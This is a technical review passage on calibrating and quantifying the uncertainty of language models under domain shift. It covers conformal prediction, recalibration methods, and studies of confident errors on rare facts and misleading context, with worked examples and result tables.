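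The way researchers learn the subspace is another reason for caution. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions, including distributed alignment search, often produce hidden states unlike any that arise naturally. Some of these states are harmless, but others can activate pathways that stay inactive on ordinary inputs. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) traces another distortion to the training objective. In one small model, copying a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state. This can happen because copying the rest of the state moves the answer the other way, and log loss keeps falling as the learned direction's effect grows. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole state removed most of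 the excess.

This weakens the argument for expecting the same subspace to work after the next shift, since that argument depends on the model using the subspace. An AUROC measured on new prompts or languages is still valid, because a subspace can predict errors whatever pathway the intervention used.

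## Turning scores into probabilities and guarantees after a shift

If a score's AUROC stays high on new prompts or languages, the score still tends to rank right answers above wrong ones, but its values may no longer match how often the answers are right.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that recalibrating scores with any strictly increasing map leaves AUROC the same in every domain, because the map preserves the scores' ranking. A good AUROC therefore can't show that a map fitted in one domain gives the right probabilities in another.

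Old labels and unlabelled data from the new domain are not enough to turn scores into accurate probabilities there. In Afrin and Shihab's proof, every question in the new domain looks the same and gets the same score. Either a quarter or three quarters of the answers could be right, and the old labels and new questions would be identical in both cases. Any procedure using only these data therefore gives the same probability $q$ in both cases, and $q$ is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. Every correction that uses no new labels therefore depends on an assumption about the new data.

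### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version:

1. Choose a score $s(x, y)$ that is high when answer $y$ seems a poor fit for question $x$. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability the model gives to $y$.
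2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of $n$ fresh labelled questions, called the calibration set.
3. Choose the share of misses to allow, $\alpha$, and take the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$.

Suppose the correct answers to nine calibration questions have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $k$ is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70. The system then returns every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If a new question's four options have probabilities of 0.48, 0.35, 0.12 and 0.05, the system returns the first two. If the top option has a probability of 0.92, the system returns only that option.

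The correct answer to the new question also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, this score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are sorted. It is among the lowest eight with a probability of 80%, and then the set contains the correct answer. In general,

$$P\bigl(y_{\text{correct}} \in C(x)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

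This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. If the scores were random noise, each of the four options would have an 80% chance of entering the set, so the sets would contain 3.2 options on average and still include the correct answer 80% of the time. A better internal uncertainty signal can make the sets smaller and more useful, but it doesn't change the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction.

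The guarantee holds only on average over questions. Angelopoulos and Bates note that with the simple score used here, coverage tends to be too low for hard groups of inputs and too high for easy ones. A change in the mix of easy and hard questions can therefore break the guarantee.

### How a shift breaks the guarantee

The argument about the ten places requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test examples doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. But if the new questions come from a harder subject, their correct answers will tend to have higher scores. If 40% of those scores exceed 0.70, the sets contain the right answer only 60% of the time, and the procedure doesn't detect the drop.

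Exchangeability can fail even when the questions don't change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) ran eight small models, varying only the temperature and numerical precision. They calibrated for 90% coverage and tested each model in a compressed 4-bit format at a temperature of 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options, coverage was 90.2% when calibration used those same settings. When calibration used one of the other eleven combinations, coverage averaged 63.9%, and with the worst combination for each model it averaged 50.8%.

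The example above shows how this can happen. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them, so a correct answer with probability 0.35 against a single rival with 0.65 falls to about 0.22, below the cut-off of 0.30. The size of the effect varied by dataset. On CommonsenseQA, average coverage under mismatched settings was still 82.7%.

Doula and Mühlhäuser restored coverage in nearly all cases by calibrating separately for each combination of settings and using the largest threshold, which made the prediction sets larger. This doesn't require questions from a new domain, because a developer can rerun the old labelled questions under every setting. Reweighting the old questions wouldn't help, because their distribution hasn't changed and every weight would be 1. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about shifts caused by social conformity,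 which also leave the input unchanged.

When the questions do change, reweighting can help if the old and new inputs overlap and each input keeps the same correct answer. In the example, suppose questions like the three highest-scoring ones are three times as common, relative to the other six, in the new domain. The nine weights add up to $6 \times 1 + 3 \times 3 = 15$. The procedure also adds a weight for the unseen question, which it treats as having an infinite score. If that weight is 3, the total is 18, and 80% of that is 14.4. The running total is only 12 at a score of 0.70 but reaches 15 at 0.90, so the threshold rises to 0.90. The set for the first new question grows from two options to three.

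For text, the weights are the main difficulty. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, turn each prompt into an embedding and train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. They use its output to estimate how much more common each old prompt is in the new domain. If the domains differ greatly, the new question's own weight can become so large that the prediction set includes every possible answer. Lin and colleagues therefore replace that weight with a fixed value, by default the largest weight in the calibration set. On MMLU, their method gave more reliable coverage than standard conformal prediction, especially under large shifts. The method needs prompts from the new domain but not answers, and it can't correct for a change in the answers.

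### Information from every layer as the conformal score

Another approach keeps the procedure but replaces the score. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) compute a score from the hidden states at every layer, reasoning that these states may still distinguish good answers from bad ones when the final probabilities no longer do.

The model first answers each question many times, 50 times for MMLU-Pro. For each sampled response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the system computes token probabilities $p_\ell$ from the hidden states at each layer $\ell$ with the model's final matrix, as MICE does. It does this once with the question $x$ in the prompt and once without it, and measures how much the question helps to predict the response:

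$$I_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[\log p_\ell(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log p_\ell(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Bigr]$$

The system adds up these values over all layers, rescales the sums to run from 0 to 1 across the responses to the same question, and averages them over the responses that give the same answer. The answer's reliability is the mean of this average and the share of samples that gave the answer. If 30 of 50 samples answer "B" and their average rescaled sum is 0.8, the reliability of "B" is $(0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7$, and its conformal score is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$.

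Sampling limits the coverage the method can guarantee. If none of the 50 samples contains the correct answer, no threshold can put it in the set. If this happens on 15% of questions, 90% coverage is impossible.

Wang and colleagues calibrated on one MMLU-Pro subject and tested on another, using five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their answer sets missed the correct answer on an average of 11.9% of questions, compared with 14.4% for SConU-Pro, an earlier conformal method based on the model's outputs. Their sets were also smaller, averaging 1.80 answers instead of 2.17. Both measures improved for all five models. On MedMCQA, a medical dataset used for both calibration and testing, the sets shrank by only about 4% for the two models tested, so the score seems to help more when the subject changes.

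The evidence that internal information helps is still limited. Half of the score is answer frequency, which requires only the model's outputs. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering dataset, the prediction sets became smaller but missed the correct answer slightly more often. An average miss rate of 11.9% would also violate a 90% coverage guarantee, and the rate for individual pairs of subjects can be higher. Wang and colleagues state that they don't prove layer-wise scores are better in general, and that these scores don't restore the formal guarantee under domain shift.

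### Agreement between two answers as a substitute for labels

Conformal sets are poorly suited to systems that must give one answer and the probability that it is correct. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, recalibrate a model's confidence score without knowing any correct answers. For each calibration question, the model generates two responses, and the system records whether their final answers agree. It then fits the increasing step function that best predicts agreement from the score. For example, if answers with a token probability of about 0.9 agree with a second response 70% of the time, the function maps 0.9 to roughly 0.7. After calibration, the model needs to generate only one response per question.

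A single pair reveals little about how consistently the model answers a question, but the average over many pairs is informative. Let $S$ be the chance that a second response would agree with the first, and let $B$ be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. For any score $U$ computed from the first response,

$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U]$$

As the number of calibration questions grows, the method's calibration error with respect to $S$ goes to zero for any distribution of questions, provided the calibration and test questions come from the same distribution. The guarantee doesn't extend to correctness, because agreement, like semantic entropy, doesn't detect errors the model makes consistently.

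One version recalibrates the probability of the whole response, averaged over tokens. Another trains a probe on the hidden state at the last token to predict agreement, then uses other questions to recalibrate the probe's score. The table shows both, along with the agreement rate among 100 extra responses to each test question, which needs no fitting. "Matched" means that the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset.

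| ECE | Maths, matched | Maths, new dataset | Factual questions, matched | Factual questions, new dataset | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.135 |
| Recalibrated token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Recalibrated probe | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
| Agreement among 100 responses | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 | 0.045 |

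For the language test, the researchers divided a multilingual mathematics dataset into language groups, such as Romance languages and others, then calibrated on one group and tested on the other. Both recalibrated scores were much better than the raw probabilities. But when they calibrated on one mathematics dataset and tested on another, recalibrated token probabilities were worse than raw ones, even though they had the lowest average ECE of the unsupervised methods on matched data.

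The last row helps explain this failure. Agreement among 100 responses still predicted correctness well on both mathematics datasets, so the assumption behind the method held. As Zollo and colleagues suggest, the relation between token probability and agreement had probably changed between the datasets. If so, a developer can collect new pairs of responses in the new domain, which takes computing time but no labels. On factual questions, agreement itself had an ECE of about 0.14, and more pairs can't remove errors the model makes consistently.

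The probe doesn't seem to rely on information that only the model's hidden states contain. On matched data, Zollo and colleagues got nearly identical results when they replaced the hidden state with another model's embedding of the question and response.

### Anchoring fine-tuning to early uncertainty

Training can also prevent some of the overconfidence that recalibration would otherwise have to remove. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that models were better calibrated early in fine-tuning, and that further training raised calibration error much more than accuracy. Their method, EUA-Cal, keeps a frozen copy of the early model and penalises later versions for moving too far from it:

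$$L = L_{\text{log loss}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{early}} \,\|\, p) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q_{\text{early}} \,\|\, p)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, $p$ is the current model's distribution over the answers, and $p_{\text{early}}$ is the early model's. The second anchor, $q_{\text{early}}$, comes from the early model's hidden states. The researchers average these states for each answer class, giving more weight to examples on which the early model favoured the correct answer. An example that lies between two class averages gets a spread-out $q_{\text{early}}$. For language models, the anchor is the original pretrained model or a copy fine-tuned for only 5 to 15 steps.

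The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, and tested it on three other multiple-choice datasets without further training. The middle column shows the lowest ECE among competing training methods on each dataset.

| ECE, Llama 3 8B tuned on ARC-Easy | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best other method | EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 6.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
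| ARC-Challenge | 18.3% | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| SciQ | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.4% | 16.1% | 12.5% |

EUA-Cal cut calibration error under shift by roughly half or more, but the remaining error was large on two of the three new datasets. Fine-tuning with EUA-Cal on ARC-Challenge gave an ECE of 3.6%, so most of the 9.3% ECE under shift comes from training on a different dataset. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge was also about two points lower with EUA-Cal than with ordinary fine-tuning. The shift tests didn't include temperature scaling, which might achieve part of the same gain with less computation.

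Xie, Tang and colleagues also report results for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the ECE of one network fell from 3.4% to 0.5%, and EUA-Cal did better than most other methods on blurred or noisy versions of the images. Their tests on detecting unfamiliar inputs also used only images, so none of these results shows how a language model's confidence behaves on a new subject.

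### An audit of recalibration across domains

A developer who wants to reuse a recalibration map might first check whether accuracy is similar in the old and new domains. Afrin and Shihab tested this idea on 13 language models acting as judges, which read another model's answer and state a probability that it is correct. These probabilities are stated confidences, not internal signals, but the mathematics of recalibration is the same for both. The test covered eight domains, including mathematics, code and summarisation, and 1,176 transfers of a map from one domain to another.

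The accuracy gap can be zero whether or not a judge stays calibrated in a new domain. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a score of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and is calibrated in the old domain. In one new domain, nothing changes. In another, the relation between score and correctness reverses, so 75% of the low-scoring answers are right but only 25% of the high-scoring ones are. Accuracy is 50% in all three domains, so the gap is zero for both new ones, but calibration error is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

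A large gap between accuracy and the average score is some evidence of a problem, because calibration error is always at least as large as that gap. If accuracy falls by 30 percentage points and the average of a previously calibrated score doesn't change, the error must be at least 0.3, but if the average score falls by the same amount, the bound is zero. Afrin and Shihab turned this bound into a test that flags harmful transfers with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Even with 1,024 labelled answers from each domain, the test caught only 13% of the transfers with a calibration error above 0.1.

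They also tested the assumptions behind correcting for a shift without new labels. They built artificial shifts of known kinds from the judges' real scores and applied a correction to each. The correction for an input shift reweighted old examples, and the correction for a shift in label frequencies estimated the new share of right answers from unlabelled scores. The ideal correction in the last column uses the true weights or frequencies.

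| Brier score | Old map | Estimated correction | Ideal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong input shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Shift in label frequencies | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Changed relation between score and correctness | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of domain | 0.362 | 0.362 | – |

The corrections worked when their assumptions held, but reweighting did not help with real changes of domain. A classifier using word counts could typically tell the old and new questions apart perfectly, so with that representation there were no overlapping questions to give extra weight to. Embeddings might reveal more overlap. Correcting for label frequencies gave a worse Brier score than the judges' raw scores in 49% of the real transfers, so these shifts were not simply changes in the share of right answers.

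### Repairs with and without new labels

A few labels from the new domain can be more useful than an elaborate correction. Afrin and Shihab fitted a temperature on 16 labelled answers from the new domain, which lowered the Brier score by 0.171 on average and did harm in 9% of transfers. Platt scaling fitted in the old domain lowered it by 0.052 and did harm in 34%. A temperature fitted on all the domains except the new one lowered it by 0.163 but did harm in 17%. ECE was still 0.254 after fitting on the new labels, down from 0.393, though each test used only 24 answers and such small samples inflate ECE.

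*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) found a similar pattern for probes on image models. One probe had an ECE of 0.004 on its original images and 0.348 on images from another source. Fitting a temperature on the original images lowered the ECE on the new ones only to 0.315. The probe needed no correction on the original images, so the fitted temperature was close to 1. Fitting the temperature on 16 labelled images from the new source lowered the ECE to 0.100, and using 32 lowered it to 0.088.

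New labels can also restore a conformal guarantee. Nine labelled questions are enough to set a finite threshold for 90% coverage, and the guarantee holds if later questions are exchangeable with them. It applies to coverage averaged over possible calibration sets. Coverage with a single set typically differs from 90% by about nine percentage points if the set has nine questions, and by a little over one point if it has 500.

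| Repair | Needed from the new domain | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Largest threshold over several settings | Nothing | Only the tested settings change |
| Layer-wise conformal score | Nothing | The score still separates right answers from wrong ones |
| Early-uncertainty anchoring | Nothing | The early model's uncertainty is still appropriate |
| Reweighting | Unlabelled questions | Inputs overlap, and the correct answer to each stays the same |
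| Correction for label frequencies | Unlabelled scores | Only the share of right answers changes |
| Binary agreement, refitted | Unlabelled questions, two responses each | Agreement matches accuracy |
| Temperature scaling, refitted | A few dozen labels or fewer | One temperature describes most of the error |
| Conformal threshold, refitted | At least nine labels for 90% coverage | Later questions resemble the labelled ones |

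Labels are also the only way to check the assumptions about correctness in the first six rows. A developer who can get even a small labelled sample can use part of it to compare a label-free repair with a refitted temperature.

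## Rare facts, unusual inputs and confident errors

A small labelled sample from a new domain usually contains few questions about obscure facts and few confident errors. A recalibrated score can therefore do well on the sample but give no warning in those cases, where a warning would be most useful.

### Rare facts and popular answers

Language models are less accurate on facts that seldom appear in their training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000. The researchers also trained a smaller model with and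 without the relevant documents for selected questions. Removing the documents sharply lowered accuracy on questions that previously had many, so the link is probably causal.

A model can be inaccurate on rare facts and still be well calibrated if its confidence falls too. Kalai and Vempala's bound on facts seen only once implies that a model will make errors, but those errors need not be confident. Whether confidence falls in practice depends partly on what the model writes in place of the missing fact.

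In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. They measured an entity's popularity by how many language versions of Wikipedia cover it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer. A model that doesn't know a film's director may name a more famous director, or the film's producer.

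Depending on the dataset, about 40% to 70% of wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. The pattern was strongest for birthplaces, where GPT-3.5's wrong answers had a median popularity of 186, compared with 75 for the right answers to the same questions. For films, the wrong answers had a lower median popularity than the right ones (5 versus 21), so the tendency to name popular entities depends on the subject.

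The models assigned more confidence to wrong answers about films and songs when more Wikipedia articles mentioned the answer together with the subject of the question. The rank correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 across the six models, after controlling for the popularity of the subject and of the answer. It was no weaker in larger Qwen2.5 models. For birthplaces it was close to zero, perhaps because so few articles mention a player and a city together. These are correlations, and the Wikipedia counts are a proxy for the models' training data, which the researchers could not inspect.

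Ni and colleagues then trained a small network to predict whether an answer is correct from output confidence and the popularity measures. The last column below shows the share of answers that a threshold on the score correctly accepts or rejects.

| Average over models and datasets | Mean confidence in wrong answers | ECE | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output confidence | 0.765 | 0.356 | 77.1% |
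| Temperature scaling | 0.590 | 0.204 | 77.1% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.305 | 0.038 | 77.1% |
| Confidence with popularity | 0.254 | 0.050 | 83.7% |
| Confidence with the model's own popularity estimates | 0.314 | 0.049 | 79.0% |

Adding popularity cut mean confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254 and ECE from 0.356 to 0.050. Most of this improvement comes from fitting the score to labelled answers. Isotonic regression, which fits an increasing step function to confidence alone, achieved about 90% of the reduction in mean confidence in wrong answers and a slightly lower ECE.

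Adding popularity improves ranking. The same small network reached an AUROC of 0.840 with confidence alone and 0.877 with the count of shared articles added. On a new dataset the gain was smaller, from 0.828 to 0.845, and adding the count made ECE slightly worse. Popularity comes from outside the model, so it isn't an internal signal, but the gain in ranking means that output confidence misses something about when a model is likely to be wrong.

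Stated confidence can respond even less to rarity. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models to recommend ten products to each of 300 Amazon customers and rate their confidence in each recommendation. When a customer's next purchase was a common item, 52.1% of Mistral Large's recommendations existed in the catalogue, compared with 28.2% when it was a rare item. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 50.0% and 40.0%. Mean stated confidence hardly differed between the two groups of customers for either model.

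The size of the drop is uncertain, because the overall averages imply that the rare-item group had only about 18 customers. The models may also have rated how well a product suited the customer instead of how likely it was to exist, as Ravikumar suggests. His results concern only the number a model reports, so token probabilities or hidden states might still have separated the real products from the invented ones.

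### Errors on questions the model can answer

Some confident errors occur on questions that the model can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, call these errors CHOKE, short for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". An answer must meet three conditions:

1. **Knowledge.** The model gives the right answer to the plain question in its most likely response and in five sampled ones.
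2. **Error.** It gives a wrong answer when the question follows a different introduction. In one version a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob are preparing for a test.
3. **Certainty.** Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold.

The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. They tested Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

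Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold. These percentages include only errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, so they don't measure how common such errors are overall. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. With the child's introduction, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned model.

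Any imperfect signal leaves some errors on the wrong side of a threshold, so these percentages alone don't show that confident errors are a separate kind of error. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions produced confident errors under both introductions. For Llama on TriviaQA, using token probability, 27.4% of the questions that produced a confident error under either introduction did so under both, compared with 3.6% for random subsets of the errors. The overlap is too large to be random noise, but it could arise simply because a model's confidence on a given question is similar under any introduction.

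Another weakness of the Alice-and-Bob introduction is that it describes Alice as the smarter student, says Bob only needs to pass, and has Bob answer the questions. A model continuing this text might reasonably write a wrong answer for Bob, and its confidence would then be about what Bob would say. Confident errors also occurred with the child's introduction, which avoids this problem.

Withholding low-certainty answers still left a substantial share of the errors in place for every model, whether the researchers measured certainty by token probability, entropy or agreement among samples. Agreement among samples did worst. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but would also withhold more right answers. *HACK* (2025), a later paper, proposes a separate score for how well a mitigation method handles confident errors and reports that this score reveals a weakness in existing methods.

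### Errors with above-average confidence

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, call a wrong answer a delusion if the model's confidence in it exceeds the model's average confidence in its right answers on the same dataset. This definition is broader because it doesn't require the model to know the right answer. They measured confidence by output probability, agreement among samples, P(True) and two forms of stated confidence.

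The table gives the share of wrong TriviaQA answers that count as delusions. For the last column, the researchers replaced each P(True) score with its rank among all answers before computing the average.

| Share of wrong answers | Output confidence | Agreement among samples | P(True) | P(True), ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 20.1% | 35.3% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 32.1% | 48.6% | 19.2% |
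| Mistral 7B | 31.7% | 17.1% | 42.5% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 53.2% | 77.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.4% | 41.9% | 71.9% | 35.7% |

The definition of a delusion partly explains the very high figures for P(True) in the two largest models. Suppose nine right answers score 0.99 and one scores 0.10. Their average is 0.90, so a wrong answer that scores 0.95 counts as a delusion even though nine of the ten right answers score higher. Using ranks removes most of this effect and lowers the figure for Llama 3.3 70B from 77.8% to 31.3%.

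Larger models made fewer errors, but whether delusions (confident errors) made up a smaller share of those errors depended on how confidence was measured. Using output confidence, delusions fell from 8.3% of all answers in the smaller Qwen model to 5.8% in the larger one, but rose slightly as a share of errors. Using stated confidence, their share of errors fell from more than three quarters to less than a third between the same two models, and ranged from 28% to 92% across all five models.

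Models were more likely to keep delusions than other errors when asked to reconsider, and less likely to decline the questions that led to them when the prompt allowed it. Fine-tuning a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong was also less effective against delusions.

Outside information worked better but had a drawback. Xu and colleagues used three other models to check Llama 3.1 8B's answers and kept an answer only if enough of those models supported it.

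| Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA | Right answers kept | Delusions | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 69.3% | 7.3% | 21.5% |
| At least one model agrees | 58.8% | 4.3% | 7.6% |
| At least two agree | 47.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| All three agree | 31.1% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Requiring one supporting vote removed 65% of the ordinary errors but only 41% of the delusions. Requiring all three votes removed most of both kinds of error, but also more than half of the right answers. Giving the model 20 retrieved passages per question cut delusions to 2.6% of all questions and raised accuracy to 88.2%, so retrieval worked much better than voting on this dataset.

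Training experiments suggest that repeating an answer in similar contexts can cause delusions by making a model confident in that answer where it is wrong. The researchers trained models on facts about fictional entities, some of them false. Delusions were more common when the false answers were concentrated on a few values than when they were spread over many. Even without false data, each delusion had on average 27 training examples with a similar question and the same wrong answer. After the researchers removed the most similar examples and retrained the model, delusions fell from 0.7% to 0.1% of all answers. These results agree with the popularity correlations and are better evidence of a cause.

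### Misleading context

Text in the prompt can also make a model confidently wrong. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) used questions that come with supporting passages and had another model rewrite the passages to include plausible falsehoods. It sampled 15 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, under three conditions: no passage, the true passage and the false passage.

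They then looked at questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly incorrectly with the false one. On these questions, uncertainty stayed low or fell in all three models, even though the passage contradicted what the model had learned.

The measure of uncertainty has a flaw, however. It uses the $K$ largest logits $a_1, \ldots, a_K$ at a token position:

$$U = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

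Adding the same number to every logit changes $U$ but leaves all token probabilities unchanged. For example, $U$ is 0.048 with five equal logits of 20 and 0.032 with five equal logits of 30, although the five tokens are equally likely in both cases. The comparison also used only the least uncertain tokens of each response, which may not be the ones that contain the answer.

An example in the paper partly answers this objection. Asked who the US president was, Qwen2.5-7B named Joe Biden. When given a passage stating that "Oliver Trump" had won the election, it began to write that name instead, and the lead of its top token over the next one grew from 4.8 to 13.2 logits, which means its probability distribution became more concentrated.

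Low uncertainty may be appropriate here, because people who supply a passage usually want the model to use it, and the model may be correctly certain about what the passage says. Token probabilities don't distinguish this certainty from certainty about the world, so a system that retrieves documents needs a separate check on whether they are reliable.

### What agreement among answers leaves out

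Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that most uncertainty methods are limited because they measure how consistent a model is, not whether it is correct. This applies to semantic entropy and to methods that graph the similarities among sampled answers and estimate how many groups the graph contains.

Methods that use only the sampled answers cannot distinguish a consistent error from a consistent correct answer. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" in all 50 samples when asked for the capital of Australia, and "Paris" in all 50 when asked for the capital of France. Semantic entropy is 0 for both, so no threshold can accept one answer and reject the other.

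The paper extends the argument to P(True), but with weaker evidence. It shows that hidden states with high and low P(True) form separate clusters in one model. But the model computes P(True) from its hidden states, so they should separate to some degree even if the score tracks the truth poorly.

Another of the paper's results fits poorly with the idea that the methods all measure the same thing. The researchers compared the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. The overlap between semantic entropy and P(True), as a share of the questions on either list, was 0.080, compared with about 0.053 for two random lists of that size. If both methods measured the same model's consistency, their lists should have overlapped far more.

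Chen and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that an uncertainty score should describe the model's belief, so a high score for a firmly believed falsehood is correct. They reply that someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know whether it is true. Another objection is that consistency predicts correctness well enough on standard benchmarks. They reply that a high AUROC comes mostly from easy cases and can hide the most dangerous errors. They are right about what AUROC measures, but consistent errors don't make consistency useless. How much these errors matter depends on how common they are among the answers a system accepts.

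As a remedy, the paper proposes keeping false alarms on correct answers below 0.1% and counting how many errors a method catches. A threshold that strict flags only the most uncertain answers, so the count reveals little about confident errors. Counting the errors among the most confident 10% of answers would measure those directly.

The paper exempts token entropy, ensembles of separately trained models, and probes trained on correctness labels. The labels tie a probe to the truth on its training data, but on unfamiliar questions it may track consistency instead.

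### Detecting persistent errors

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested whether signals from inside a model can find errors that survive rewording. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. They then sorted the questions that a model had initially answered wrongly into three groups:

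- **Recoverable errors**, where at least one version of the prompt produced the right answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty**, where no version did, but the model admitted doubt at least once.
- **Persistent errors**, where the model was wrong every time and never admitted doubt.

When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were persistent. When one of the instructions invited the model to reply "I don't know", the share fell to 4%, and the model expressed uncertainty in most of the cases that were no longer persistent errors. A simple change of prompt therefore exposed doubt about most of these questions.

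Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 34.2% of the persistent errors under the first set of instructions and 50.4% under the second. They missed about 36% of the recoverable errors under both. The 50.4% average covers only the errors that remained after the model had a chance to admit doubt, about 4% of all errors. The detectors' miss rates for these errors also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points.

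Detectors that read hidden states or attention caught more persistent errors than detectors based on wording or on agreement among answers. They also caught a larger share of persistent errors than of recoverable ones. This is evidence against the strongest form of the consistency critique, since the model seems to contain some information about persistent errors. But only four methods read hidden states or attention, and the miss rates don't account for false alarms on right answers, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero.

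Probes also did relatively well on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. In three models, Zhou and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60 for average token log-probability and 0.73 to 0.76 for a probe on averaged hidden states. On TriviaQA the two methods were nearly equal. But Zhou and colleagues did not test the probes on answers based on false passages, so it is unknown whether hidden states reveal that kind of error. They also trained and tested each probe on the same kind of question, and Liu and colleagues' probe for TruthfulQA had dropped almost to chance on other datasets.

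*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tested detectors that use the answering model's own signals and found that they performed poorly on errors the model repeats across samples. However, such errors are often specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. The paper therefore trained a probe on the hidden states of a second model as it read the first model's answer. This improved detection substantially on both familiar data and new datasets, and larger second models from a different family helped most.

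*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) found that comparing two models' answers raised the estimated limit on how well errors can be detected, even when the second model was weaker. To save computation, its method uses the second model only when the first model's sampled answers agree moderately with each other. This is efficient for ordinary errors, but a wrong answer repeated in every sample would never reach the second model. Checking a random share of the most consistent answers would at least show how common such errors are.

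### Unusual inputs and likely errors

A different approach looks for inputs that produce unusual hidden states. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance from the average state $\mu$ on familiar inputs:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the familiar states, so the distance accounts for how much they normally vary in each direction. Suppose two independent directions have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A state 10 units from the average along the second direction has a distance of 1, while a state 5 units away along the first has a distance of 5. The local outlier factor instead compares densities, and is high when familiar examples are much sparser around the new state than around its nearest neighbours. Neither measure requires examples of wrong answers.

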